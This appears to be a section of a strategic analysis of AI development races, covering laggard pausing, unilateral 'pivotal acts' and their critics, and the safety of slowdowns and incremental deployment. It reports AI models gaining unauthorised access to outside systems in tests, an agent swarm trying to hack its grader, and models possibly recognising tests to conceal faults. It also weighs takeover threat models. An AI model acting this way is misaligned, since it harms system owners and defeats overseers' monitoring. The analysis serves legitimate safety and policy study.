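A competitor that is losing might be expected to take more risks, but there is also an argument that it should stop racing. If it can't win whatever it does, racing only keeps up the pressure on the leader, and it would be better off losing to a leader that has had time to make its AI safe.

Suppose a race between a leader and a laggard has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the laggard publicly stops, the leader slows down too, and the chance falls to 30%. The laggard values its own victory at 100, the leader's at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. Pausing is then worth 0.7 × 40 = 28. Racing is worth 20 plus 30 times the laggard's chance of finishing first, so a risk-neutral laggard should pause if that chance is below about 27%. An outcome-averse laggard that squares probabilities should pause if it is below 80%. A laggard averse to risk in the difference it makes,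 measured against a baseline in which the leader doesn't slow down, should pause if it is below 33%.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its capability lead divided by enmity, so the leader becomes safer when a laggard drops further back. With enmity at 0.6, widening the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 raises the leader's safety from 50% to 75%. The laggard also benefits, because a disaster that would harm it too becomes less likely.

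The argument needs several conditions to hold:

- **The laggard has little chance of winning.** Luck, a breakthrough or stolen technology can make that hard to judge.
- **Second place is worth little.** If a slightly weaker AI still brings profits or protection, a laggard that stops gives those up.
- **The laggard prefers the leader's controlled AI to an uncontrolled one.** If the leader's victory is worth −40 to the laggard, a pause that helps the leader keep control makes the result worse.
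- **The leader can see that the laggard has stopped.**
- **The leader's lead is long enough that it can pause and still win if the laggard starts again.**
- **The leader uses the time to reduce the risk.** If it speeds on regardless, the laggard has given up its chance for nothing.

A leader that tries to create these conditions by racing harder, to make its rival's position hopeless, increases the danger if the rival doesn't give up. It is less risky for the laggard to invite inspections or for the leader to credibly promise to share the benefits.

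Emery-Xu and colleagues describe something similar among states that could have built nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability, but the existing powers were visibly far ahead, and both countries chose peaceful nuclear technology under a treaty. North Korea, which was much more hostile, started a weapons programme anyway. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives a similar result. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, while a capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners.

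In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then both pace themselves. The follower has no reason to stop racing before it catches up, because slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait. That model has no finish line, and the firm in second place keeps earning money. AI companies are in much the same position today, since several of them sell competing models. A company in second place therefore has a weaker reason to pause than a state that expects one winner to dominate everyone else. A laggard that does expect one winner, and finds the likely winner unacceptable, has a reason to gamble instead.

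## Can expecting to lose justify a unilateral pivotal act?

In the worked example, the pivotal act ranks fourth of five for a risk-neutral actor and last for an actor averse to risk in how much difference their own actions make. Defenders of the act would answer that the example is too optimistic, because it gives every other strategy a fair chance of going well. Their case starts from the belief that humanity is losing.

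### Where the idea came from

In the early writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a pivotal act didn't have to involve force. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he wrote for, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry compares AI research to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. One example in the entry is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster, which would give them time to solve alignment.

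In MIRI's (2017) view, the most likely route to a good future was for a trustworthy project with a technological lead to build an AI with only the abilities needed to end the period of acute danger. Humanity could then take its time deciding what it wanted. MIRI knew of no project fit for this role.

The best-known version of the argument is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. If the careful ones only hold back, they delay the disaster but don't prevent it, so whoever gets there first must use its AI to stop the rest. His example of roughly how much power this would take is destroying all AI chips, though he says he doesn't advocate it. He also denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", tasks that a harmless AI could do and that would still stop everyone else, because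 he argues that if people can't work out how to do something themselves, an AI that can do it is already dangerous.

Anyone who wants to win a race faces the same problem. Gwern Branwen asks in *Winning Arms Races* what the winner does next if its rivals can catch up. While the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to bomb Moscow. Branwen thinks bombing might in theory have preserved the lead but was never going to happen. If the leader won't use its lead against rivals, the lead lasts only until they catch up, so many plans for racing depend on a pivotal act that their supporters haven't described.

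### Why a loser wants variance

Suppose that avoiding catastrophe takes 10 units of readiness, a rough total of safety research, good institutions and time. An actor certain to end up with 6 units will fail. If it can exchange them for an even chance of 0 or 12, its average is still 6, but it succeeds half the time. An actor certain of 11 units should refuse an even chance of 5 or 17, because it would then fail half the time.

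Each actor is maximising its chance of success, not seeking risk. Because success and failure are the only outcomes, a different attitude to risk wouldn't change either actor's choice.

The threshold doesn't have to be sharp. Suppose the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(10−x)), where x is readiness. This logistic curve rises steeply around 10 and slowly on either side. Six units then give a 1.8% chance of success, while the gamble on 0 or 12 gives 44%. Eleven units give 73%, while the gamble on 5 or 17 gives 50%.

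Startup founders often hear similar advice. A company that will run out of money before it breaks even should make bold bets, while a company on course for profit shouldn't stake most of its value even on favourable ones. In a famous story, FedEx founder Frederick Smith took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas after a lender refused him a loan. The money was too little to pay a $24,000 fuel bill, but he won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered the bill and kept the company going for another week.

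But a founder who goes bankrupt can start another company, and FedEx's collapse wouldn't have bankrupted its competitors. An AI developer that loses control of a powerful system may destroy everyone else as well as itself.

### Playing to your outs

In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, partly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. He thought survival so unlikely that doubling the chance would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds, so that going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for about as much as going from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. The log odds rise whenever the chance of survival does, so the best plan stays the same, but small improvements to a tiny chance feel worth the effort.

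Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with the goal but found the slogan depressing. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage, works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs"), and plays as if one of them will turn up. Ladish added that this didn't justify crazy or violent plans, most of which wouldn't work, and that someone with no outs should start looking for some.

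Readers of Ladish's post worried about the slogan because a card player knows what is in the deck, and nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. One reader pointed out that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few people drawn to dangerous plans could outweigh many whom the slogan had encouraged to do useful work. Ladish was more worried about discouragement. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of plans had hurt their motivation.

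### When a long shot is a bad bet

The argument for gambling depends on the forecast of defeat being right. Suppose the actor doesn't know whether it is on course for 6 units or 11. The gamble succeeds half the time in either case, while the steady plan succeeds if the figure is 11. The actor should then gamble only if it is more than 50% sure that it is losing. If the gamble would work only one time in ten, the actor needs to be more than 90% sure.

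Few people have earned that much confidence about AI. According to MIRI (2024), its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that this assumption was completely wrong. One reader of MIRI's strategy thought its current pessimism might be premature too, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment. A new approach can resolve a problem that has occupied a field for decades, as when Einstein showed that physicists didn't need the ether they had been looking for.

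The gamble may also ruin other people's chances. Suppose the rest of the world has a 15% chance of solving the problem without the actor, and the actor's gamble has a 10% chance. If a failed gamble leaves everyone else free to carry on, the total chance is 1 − 0.85 × 0.9, or 23.5%. If a failed gamble destroys their chances, the total is 10%, less than the 15% chance without the gamble. A failed pivotal act belongs in the second case because it could start a war, release an uncontrolled AI or make governments unwilling to trust any AI developer.

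The readiness example also assumes that all failures are equally bad. If 6 units would instead lead to a damaged world that could recover, an actor averse to bad outcomes might choose that world over a gamble, just as it prefers a certain 40 to an even chance of 100 or 0.

Yudkowsky sees little between extinction and success. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that alignment would be solved if there were any survivors. That standard is reasonable if extinction is nearly certain otherwise. Someone who thinks humanity would most likely survive without a pivotal act, though in a muddled and damaged state, has much more to lose from one.

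### One mistaken actor is enough

Suppose five actors could each carry out a pivotal act that would do harm. All five mean well and study the question carefully, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the act would do good. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that somebody acts. With ten actors, that chance rises to 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the member most optimistic about the act effectively decides for everyone, and that member is the most likely to be wrong.

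Each actor can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. To bring the group's chance of a harmful act back down to 10%, each of the five would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2%. A vote works better, because if at least three of the five must approve, the chance that they wrongly go ahead is under 1%. These figures assume the actors' mistakes are independent. If all five have read the same essays and share the same blind spot, a vote protects them much less.

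The unilateralist's curse applies to the argument in *AGI Ruin*, which expects about half a dozen actors to gain the necessary power within two years. An actor that decides it must act alone should ask why the others, who know much the same facts, haven't reached the same conclusion. The others may be less brave or less able, but the actor may also be mistaken.

Consultation is also risky, because a group that needs three votes may fail to approve the act in time even if it really is humanity's only hope. A treaty that needs every party's consent has the opposite weakness to a unilateral act. If five parties each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, they will block a good treaty 41% of the time.

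### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. He considers an institution that means to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, through sabotage or threats. It would have to hire people who are comfortable with an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Outsiders would be reluctant to work with it, and its own staff would come to suspect one another of disloyalty as the team grew. If it obtained a powerful technology, the pressure to use it before competitors could respond would make rash decisions hard to stop.

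The plan also changes how rivals behave. Staff move between companies, so rivals will probably hear about it. They will then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and to try to act first. Governments would have the same motive to strike first as in a race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect a race to raise the risk of war between great powers as well.

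Critch accepts the premises of the usual argument for the act. AGI could cause extinction, and if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. He denies that the first developer must therefore destroy its competitors' hardware. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can help to regulate everyone. Critch does want humanity to have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build and use those means.

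Critch's later post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes that many institutions bring about the change together. His example is a far more secure internet, combined with a network of devices that can disable hardware running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built parts of it in their own territory. He admits that a pivotal process takes much more coordination and may not succeed. But it can happen piece by piece, and it doesn't require a laboratory whose staff are willing to break into other people's property.

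Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the network, how it would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to join. He wrote that he had chosen the example of destroying all AI chips to be frank that such things are scary. Other readers doubted the technology, since a rogue AI might be able to hack any system complex enough to recognise it.

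In the discussion of his first post, Critch argued that people who consider only the act ignore the effects of intending it beforehand. A critic replied that the important question was whether aiming for a unilateral act would still help on balance, even if planning one caused problems. Some defenders of unilateral acts also want a competent worldwide effort, but expect that none will exist in time, which leaves the decision to whoever has the technology. Some people who think humanity needs a pivotal act still wouldn't recommend one to today's frontier developers, because they think that people who push AI capabilities forward have already shown poor judgement.

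Many of Critch's objections don't apply to peaceful pivotal acts. A reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested using AGI to run thousands of fast software copies of the best human thinkers, much like the example in the Arbital entry. That wouldn't require destroying anybody's property, but rivals might still fear it because whoever controlled the copies would soon have an enormous advantage.

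### How a credible plan can start a race

A simple game in the forum post *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics* supports part of Critch's argument. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to accelerate. Both value catastrophe at −1 and the status quo at 0. Suppose each values building the first friendly AI at 1 and seeing the other build it at 0.5.

With a credible pivotal act, the outcome depends only on the first AI, because a friendly one immediately takes control of all other AI development. The world therefore faces a single risk of catastrophe, whether one developer accelerates or both do. If one is already accelerating, the other adds no danger by joining and gains an even chance of finishing first, so it joins even if the chance of catastrophe is 90%. Both developers racing is therefore always an equilibrium.

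Without the act, each developer's AI carries its own separate risk, so joining the race makes the world more dangerous. With the values above, both accelerate only if the chance of catastrophe per AI is below about 14%. If that chance is above 50%, neither accelerates, whatever the other does. A credible plan for a pivotal act removes this protection. At 60%, for example, both developers would hold back without the plan. Both holding back is still an equilibrium with the plan, but so is a race with a 60% chance of killing everyone.

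A defender of the act can argue that if both developers are going to race anyway, two separate risks of 60% combine to 84%, while the act keeps the total at 60%. In this game, the plan makes a given race safer but also makes a race more likely to begin. The game also assumes that a friendly AI always stops its rivals, and it leaves out any war that follows.

### MIRI's turn to a halt

*AGI Ruin* claimed that restraint only delays disaster unless hardware and software progress stops completely across the whole Earth. In 2022 Yudkowsky had little hope of such a halt, but the following year MIRI made it its main goal. It did so because, it said, it had lost more of its hope in technical solutions, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. One encouraging sign was the audience for Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide moratorium. MIRI still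 thought such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed less likely to work. By MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, public communication and policy change were its top priority.

MIRI was still pessimistic, but it had moved to a different long shot that does much less damage if it fails. If governments refuse a treaty, the world is roughly where it was before and others can keep trying other plans, whereas a failed pivotal act may kill everyone.

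In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers drafted an example of such a treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they don't think the political will exists yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance compares this course with a pivotal act by a state, in which a US national project races to superintelligence and then controls AI development worldwide. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, the page *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead* rejects the hope that careful people could win such a race safely. It argues that who builds superintelligence makes no difference, because nobody knows how to control it.

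Other groups now propose something close to Critch's pivotal process. A July 2026 essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends a verified slowdown among all the major powers. Companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence and let outsiders inspect everything except the models themselves. When Critch wrote in 2022, it was easier to argue that nobody outside the laboratories would ever help.

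### When could the act come first?

In the original worked example, a pivotal act works only if the rivals would also have joined a slowdown. But Yudkowsky expected rivals to refuse any agreement and wanted an act that would work anyway. This version therefore gives the act its own chance of success, the same in every state. As before, a successful act is worth 100 when alignment is easy and 60 when it is hard. A failed act is worth 0. The next table shows how high the chance of success must be for the act to rank first, under the original beliefs and under those of a pessimist who gives easy alignment and willing rivals only a 10% chance each.

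| Attitude | Original beliefs (50% each) | Pessimist (10% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 63% | 27% |
| Outcome-averse | 65% | 43% |
| Difference-making | 70% | 49% |

Expecting to lose makes the act more attractive under all three attitudes. For a pessimist, racing is worth only 10 on average and the best alternative, incremental deployment, only 17, so a risk-neutral pessimist needs little more than a one-in-four chance of success to prefer the act. Aversion to bad outcomes raises that to 43%, because incremental deployment never scores below 10 and the act may score 0. An actor averse to risk in the difference it makes is the hardest to persuade, by a small margin. Its main worry is turning a tolerable world into a catastrophe, which matters less to a pessimist, who thinks the world would probably have been lost anyway.

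Pessimism about alignment is also a reason to doubt that the act would work. If alignment is probably hard, then the AI that carries out the act is probably hard to control too, and Yudkowsky argues that no system weak enough to be safe could carry it out. The act therefore ranks first only for someone who thinks that general alignment is nearly hopeless, that rivals will not agree to stop and could not resist the act, and that a dangerous system can still be controlled for one enormous task.

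That chance must also cover four steps. The actor has to develop the necessary AI first, keep control of it, overcome any resistance, and give up its power or use it well. If each step has a 70% chance, the act works 24% of the time, which is too low to justify it under any of the three risk attitudes. At 80% a step it works 41% of the time, which is enough for a risk-neutral pessimist but not for the other two. Someone who shares MIRI's present view of alignment would put the chance of keeping control far below 70%.

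## How safe are slowdown and incremental deployment themselves?

In the worked example, slowdown and incremental deployment rank highest for an actor averse to bad outcomes. That ranking assumes that incremental deployment keeps people alive even when alignment is hard, and that a slowdown that rivals join always buys enough time to solve alignment. If either assumption fails, the corresponding strategy is also risky.

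### What small steps depend on

Incremental deployment means repeatedly releasing a model, observing it and correcting its faults before proceeding. It limits the damage only if faults show up while the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe and the developer can still undo the harm.

Faults don't always show up promptly. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, and that a fourth incident came to light in August, after staff had started gathering material for METR,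 an independent evaluator of AI systems. That incident dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's own records for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in the reports it publishes with its models.

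A capable model might also hide its faults. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the developer takes the next step with more confidence than it should.

Some harm can't be undone. A developer can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't recall a stolen copy of a model or an AI running on hijacked machines. Amodei describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and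 cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A fault that gives developers a useful warning in one generation of models can cause a disaster in the next.

Good behaviour in current models may also be weak evidence of how future models will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

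The clearest evidence on this point is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's own safety case. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

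If the risk is low because models are still weak, a clean record so far is poor evidence about the next step, because each step makes them stronger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research. At that pace, a fault that stays hidden for seven months lasts through as much progress as used to take fourteen. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

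### If small steps fail when alignment is hard

If the loop fails completely when alignment is hard, incremental deployment scores 0 in the two hard-alignment states instead of 30 and 10. Its outcome-averse score is then (3 × 60 + 1 × 80) / 16 = 16.25, and it drops from first to last among the four active strategies, just behind the pivotal act at 17.5.

| Attitude | Original score and rank | Score and rank if small steps fail |
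|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 45, second | 35, fourth |
| Outcome-averse | 30, first | 16.25, fourth |
| Difference-making | 18.75, first | 6.25, third |

The ranking changes even at risks far below the extreme assumption of total failure. Suppose that, when alignment is hard, a fault has some chance of slipping through and causing a permanent catastrophe, and that the payoffs are otherwise 30 and 10 as before. For an outcome-averse actor, the slowdown ranks first once that chance exceeds about 7%, and racing overtakes incremental deployment at about 31%.

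These chances build up over many releases. If a developer makes ten releases on the way to superhuman AI, each with an independent 3% chance of a fatal oversight, the chance of at least one is about 26%. To keep it under 7%, the chance per release would have to be below about 0.75%, and nobody can currently show that it is. The incidents of 2026 count slightly in favour of small steps, since all of them were recoverable, but they happened while the models were still too weak to do irreversible harm.

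### Danger by the month and danger by the step

Slowing down also carries risks. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates every month because the model keeps getting chances to escape control. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast.

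A slower pace spreads the same steps over more months, so the total step hazard stays the same while the extra months add state hazard. Suppose there are ten steps to superhuman AI, each with a step hazard of 0.03, and each month of operation adds a state hazard of 0.01. Hazards add up, and a total of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). At one step a month, the total is 0.4, a 33% chance of catastrophe. At one step every three months, it is 0.6, a 45% chance.

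So extra time helps if researchers use it to make every later model less dangerous, but not by itself. If safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard each month, the chance of catastrophe in this example is about 24% at the fast pace and 19% at the slow one.

The 8.3% comes from Gan's scenario, which applies the 18 months and 75% risk of Gan's three-laboratory race to a single laboratory at full speed. In this scenario, state and step hazard are equally large at full speed, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Computing power doubles every six months, with half of it going to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers.

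Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the danger, about 1.6% per month for each of three companies, and a deadline, with no milestone arriving more than 12 months late. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve its danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip devoted to safety, so the whole job takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule would let the regulator keep both promises.

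In Gan's best-performing policy, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, while the rest continue safety research. The laboratory keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Even at that lower limit, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

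Customers get no service until the 30 months are over, so they lose all of the first two years' value and 13% of the value over five years. A regulator that could rule out productivity below the assumed figure could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning, which loses 4.1% of the value over five years. At the assumed productivity, this version also leaves an 8% risk.

Whether slowing down is safe therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan derived the 8.3% from a judgement by the AI Futures Project that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. If safety research achieves nothing, several ways of slowing down increase the risk of catastrophe. Capping the share of computing power for capability research raises it by 5.4 percentage points, and making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8. The 75% starting risk is also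 a judgement, and a high one. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk doesn't change the productivity thresholds if the ceiling falls in proportion.

In the main scenario, a year's pause that moves research computing into safety works best at the very start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Late in the 18 months, a pause increases the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. Waiting is better if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early lessons become outdated. Bostrom assumes both when he advises pausing late. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause begins in month 9, but it lowers the risk by only about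 three percentage points more than an immediate pause.

The scenario assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, and it represents the laboratory's rival only as a deadline. It still shows that the slowdown's payoff of 65 in the worked example is fragile. If extra time might fail to solve a hard alignment problem, and failure would cause a catastrophe, an outcome-averse actor should prefer the slowdown to racing only if the chance of success is above about 82%.

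### The pacing proposals of 2026

The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatures and acknowledges that the world doesn't yet have the tools it asks for. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the AI Futures Project:

- **A temporary pause** on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it is to make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
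- **Minimum shares of computing power**, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research.
- **A lag on the models that companies use for AI research.** Researchers could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, for instance.
- **A cap on risk**, such as a 1% existential risk per month for each company, which independent assessors would estimate.

Lifland and colleagues thought the cap was the ideal option but the hardest to run well, because its estimates are subjective and an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them. They would start with the simplest options and work towards the cap.

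Amodei's plans put more weight on checking what companies do. In September he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning powerful ones. He argues that even "an extra year or two" of work on current models could now greatly reduce the risk.

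In his November sequel, Amodei calls for laws that require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build its successors. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining, the large first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

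Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much time these measures gain. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure, a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies may use to make models more capable.

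| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait, applied throughout | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work (Lifland); 126 days for superintelligence with a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
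| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

The figures that overlap roughly agree, but they aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress speeds up. The delays are short because research continues in the meantime. During a waiting period, a company's researchers use the best model already in service, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean say that even the year gained from a 15% cap is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use it to agree on something more lasting.

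Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. Lifland is more favourable and sees some value in practising the waiting period. In the worked example, though, a delay of days doesn't usefully count as a slowdown, so an actor that takes one and otherwise continues at full speed still belongs in the racing row.

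OpenAI has proposed a different approach, industry-wide limits on AI capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits measured by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to require safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such limits would turn incremental deployment into a shared rule, with fixed points at which everyone has to stop and correct faults. But a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build something dangerous, because further training can make a model better at long tasks while hardly changing how well it predicts text.

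### Cheating and catching up

Race models explain why a rival may keep racing while others hold back, so an agreement to slow down needs a way to detect this. Large amounts of computing power are fairly easy to detect, and inspectors can plausibly tell training from serving customers. It is much harder to tell safety research from capability research. Lifland and colleagues would avoid that judgement by requiring companies to publish nearly everything they produce with the computing power they assign to safety, since few would publish a valuable capability advance. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they divide their computing power and an independent auditor to check. In their illustration, a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research moves most of that to serving customers, which reduces the financial loss.

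Rivals may also catch up without cheating. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States can't do it alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard for an international deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

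Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States' lead of a few months matters less than its computing power, which is about nine times China's. As AI improves, computing power turns more directly into AI researchers, experiments and workers, so a country with more computing power could slow down and still recover its position. Parrack considers three ways this could fail: China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer secrets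 to steal.

These arguments apply more to a government than to a company, because a nine-to-one advantage over China doesn't help an American company that slows down while its American rivals continue.

The worked example assumes that a slowdown always holds once rivals join it. It might instead collapse, through cheating or a rival's breakthrough. If a collapse leaves the world as if the actor had stood aside, a one-in-seven chance of collapse is enough for an outcome-averse actor to rate the slowdown and racing equally.

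### Badly run pauses

A pause can leave the world in a worse position than before. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls halting AI and then resuming from a weaker position a blunder. He prefers pacing, which lets governments speed up or slow down as security improves or falls behind. But he complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, and he expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version after the next scare unless somebody works out the details soon. Shengjia Zhao, who signed the employees' statement, similarly writes there that pacing has to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

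One danger of a pause is a sudden catch-up, because chips accumulate while research is on hold and companies can use them all at once when it resumes. In Gan's model, this catch-up can help. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory later spends less time at the most dangerous levels of capability. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13. The early benefit also assumes that taking a step twice as fast makes it no more dangerous. If haste leads to mistakes, as supporters of a slowdown generally believe, the rush after a pause could cancel what the pause gained.

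A failed slowdown matters most to an actor who is averse to risk in the difference it makes. The worked example assumes that an actor whose rivals refuse to slow down loses nothing by trying. If its restraint instead lets a somewhat worse rival win when alignment is easy, leaving a world worth 30 instead of 40, the slowdown's outcome-averse score falls only from 28.75 to about 25.6, still just ahead of racing. The slowdown's difference-making score halves, from 8.75 to about 4.4, because the actor now does harm in one of the four states, and that state gets seven sixteenths of the weight.
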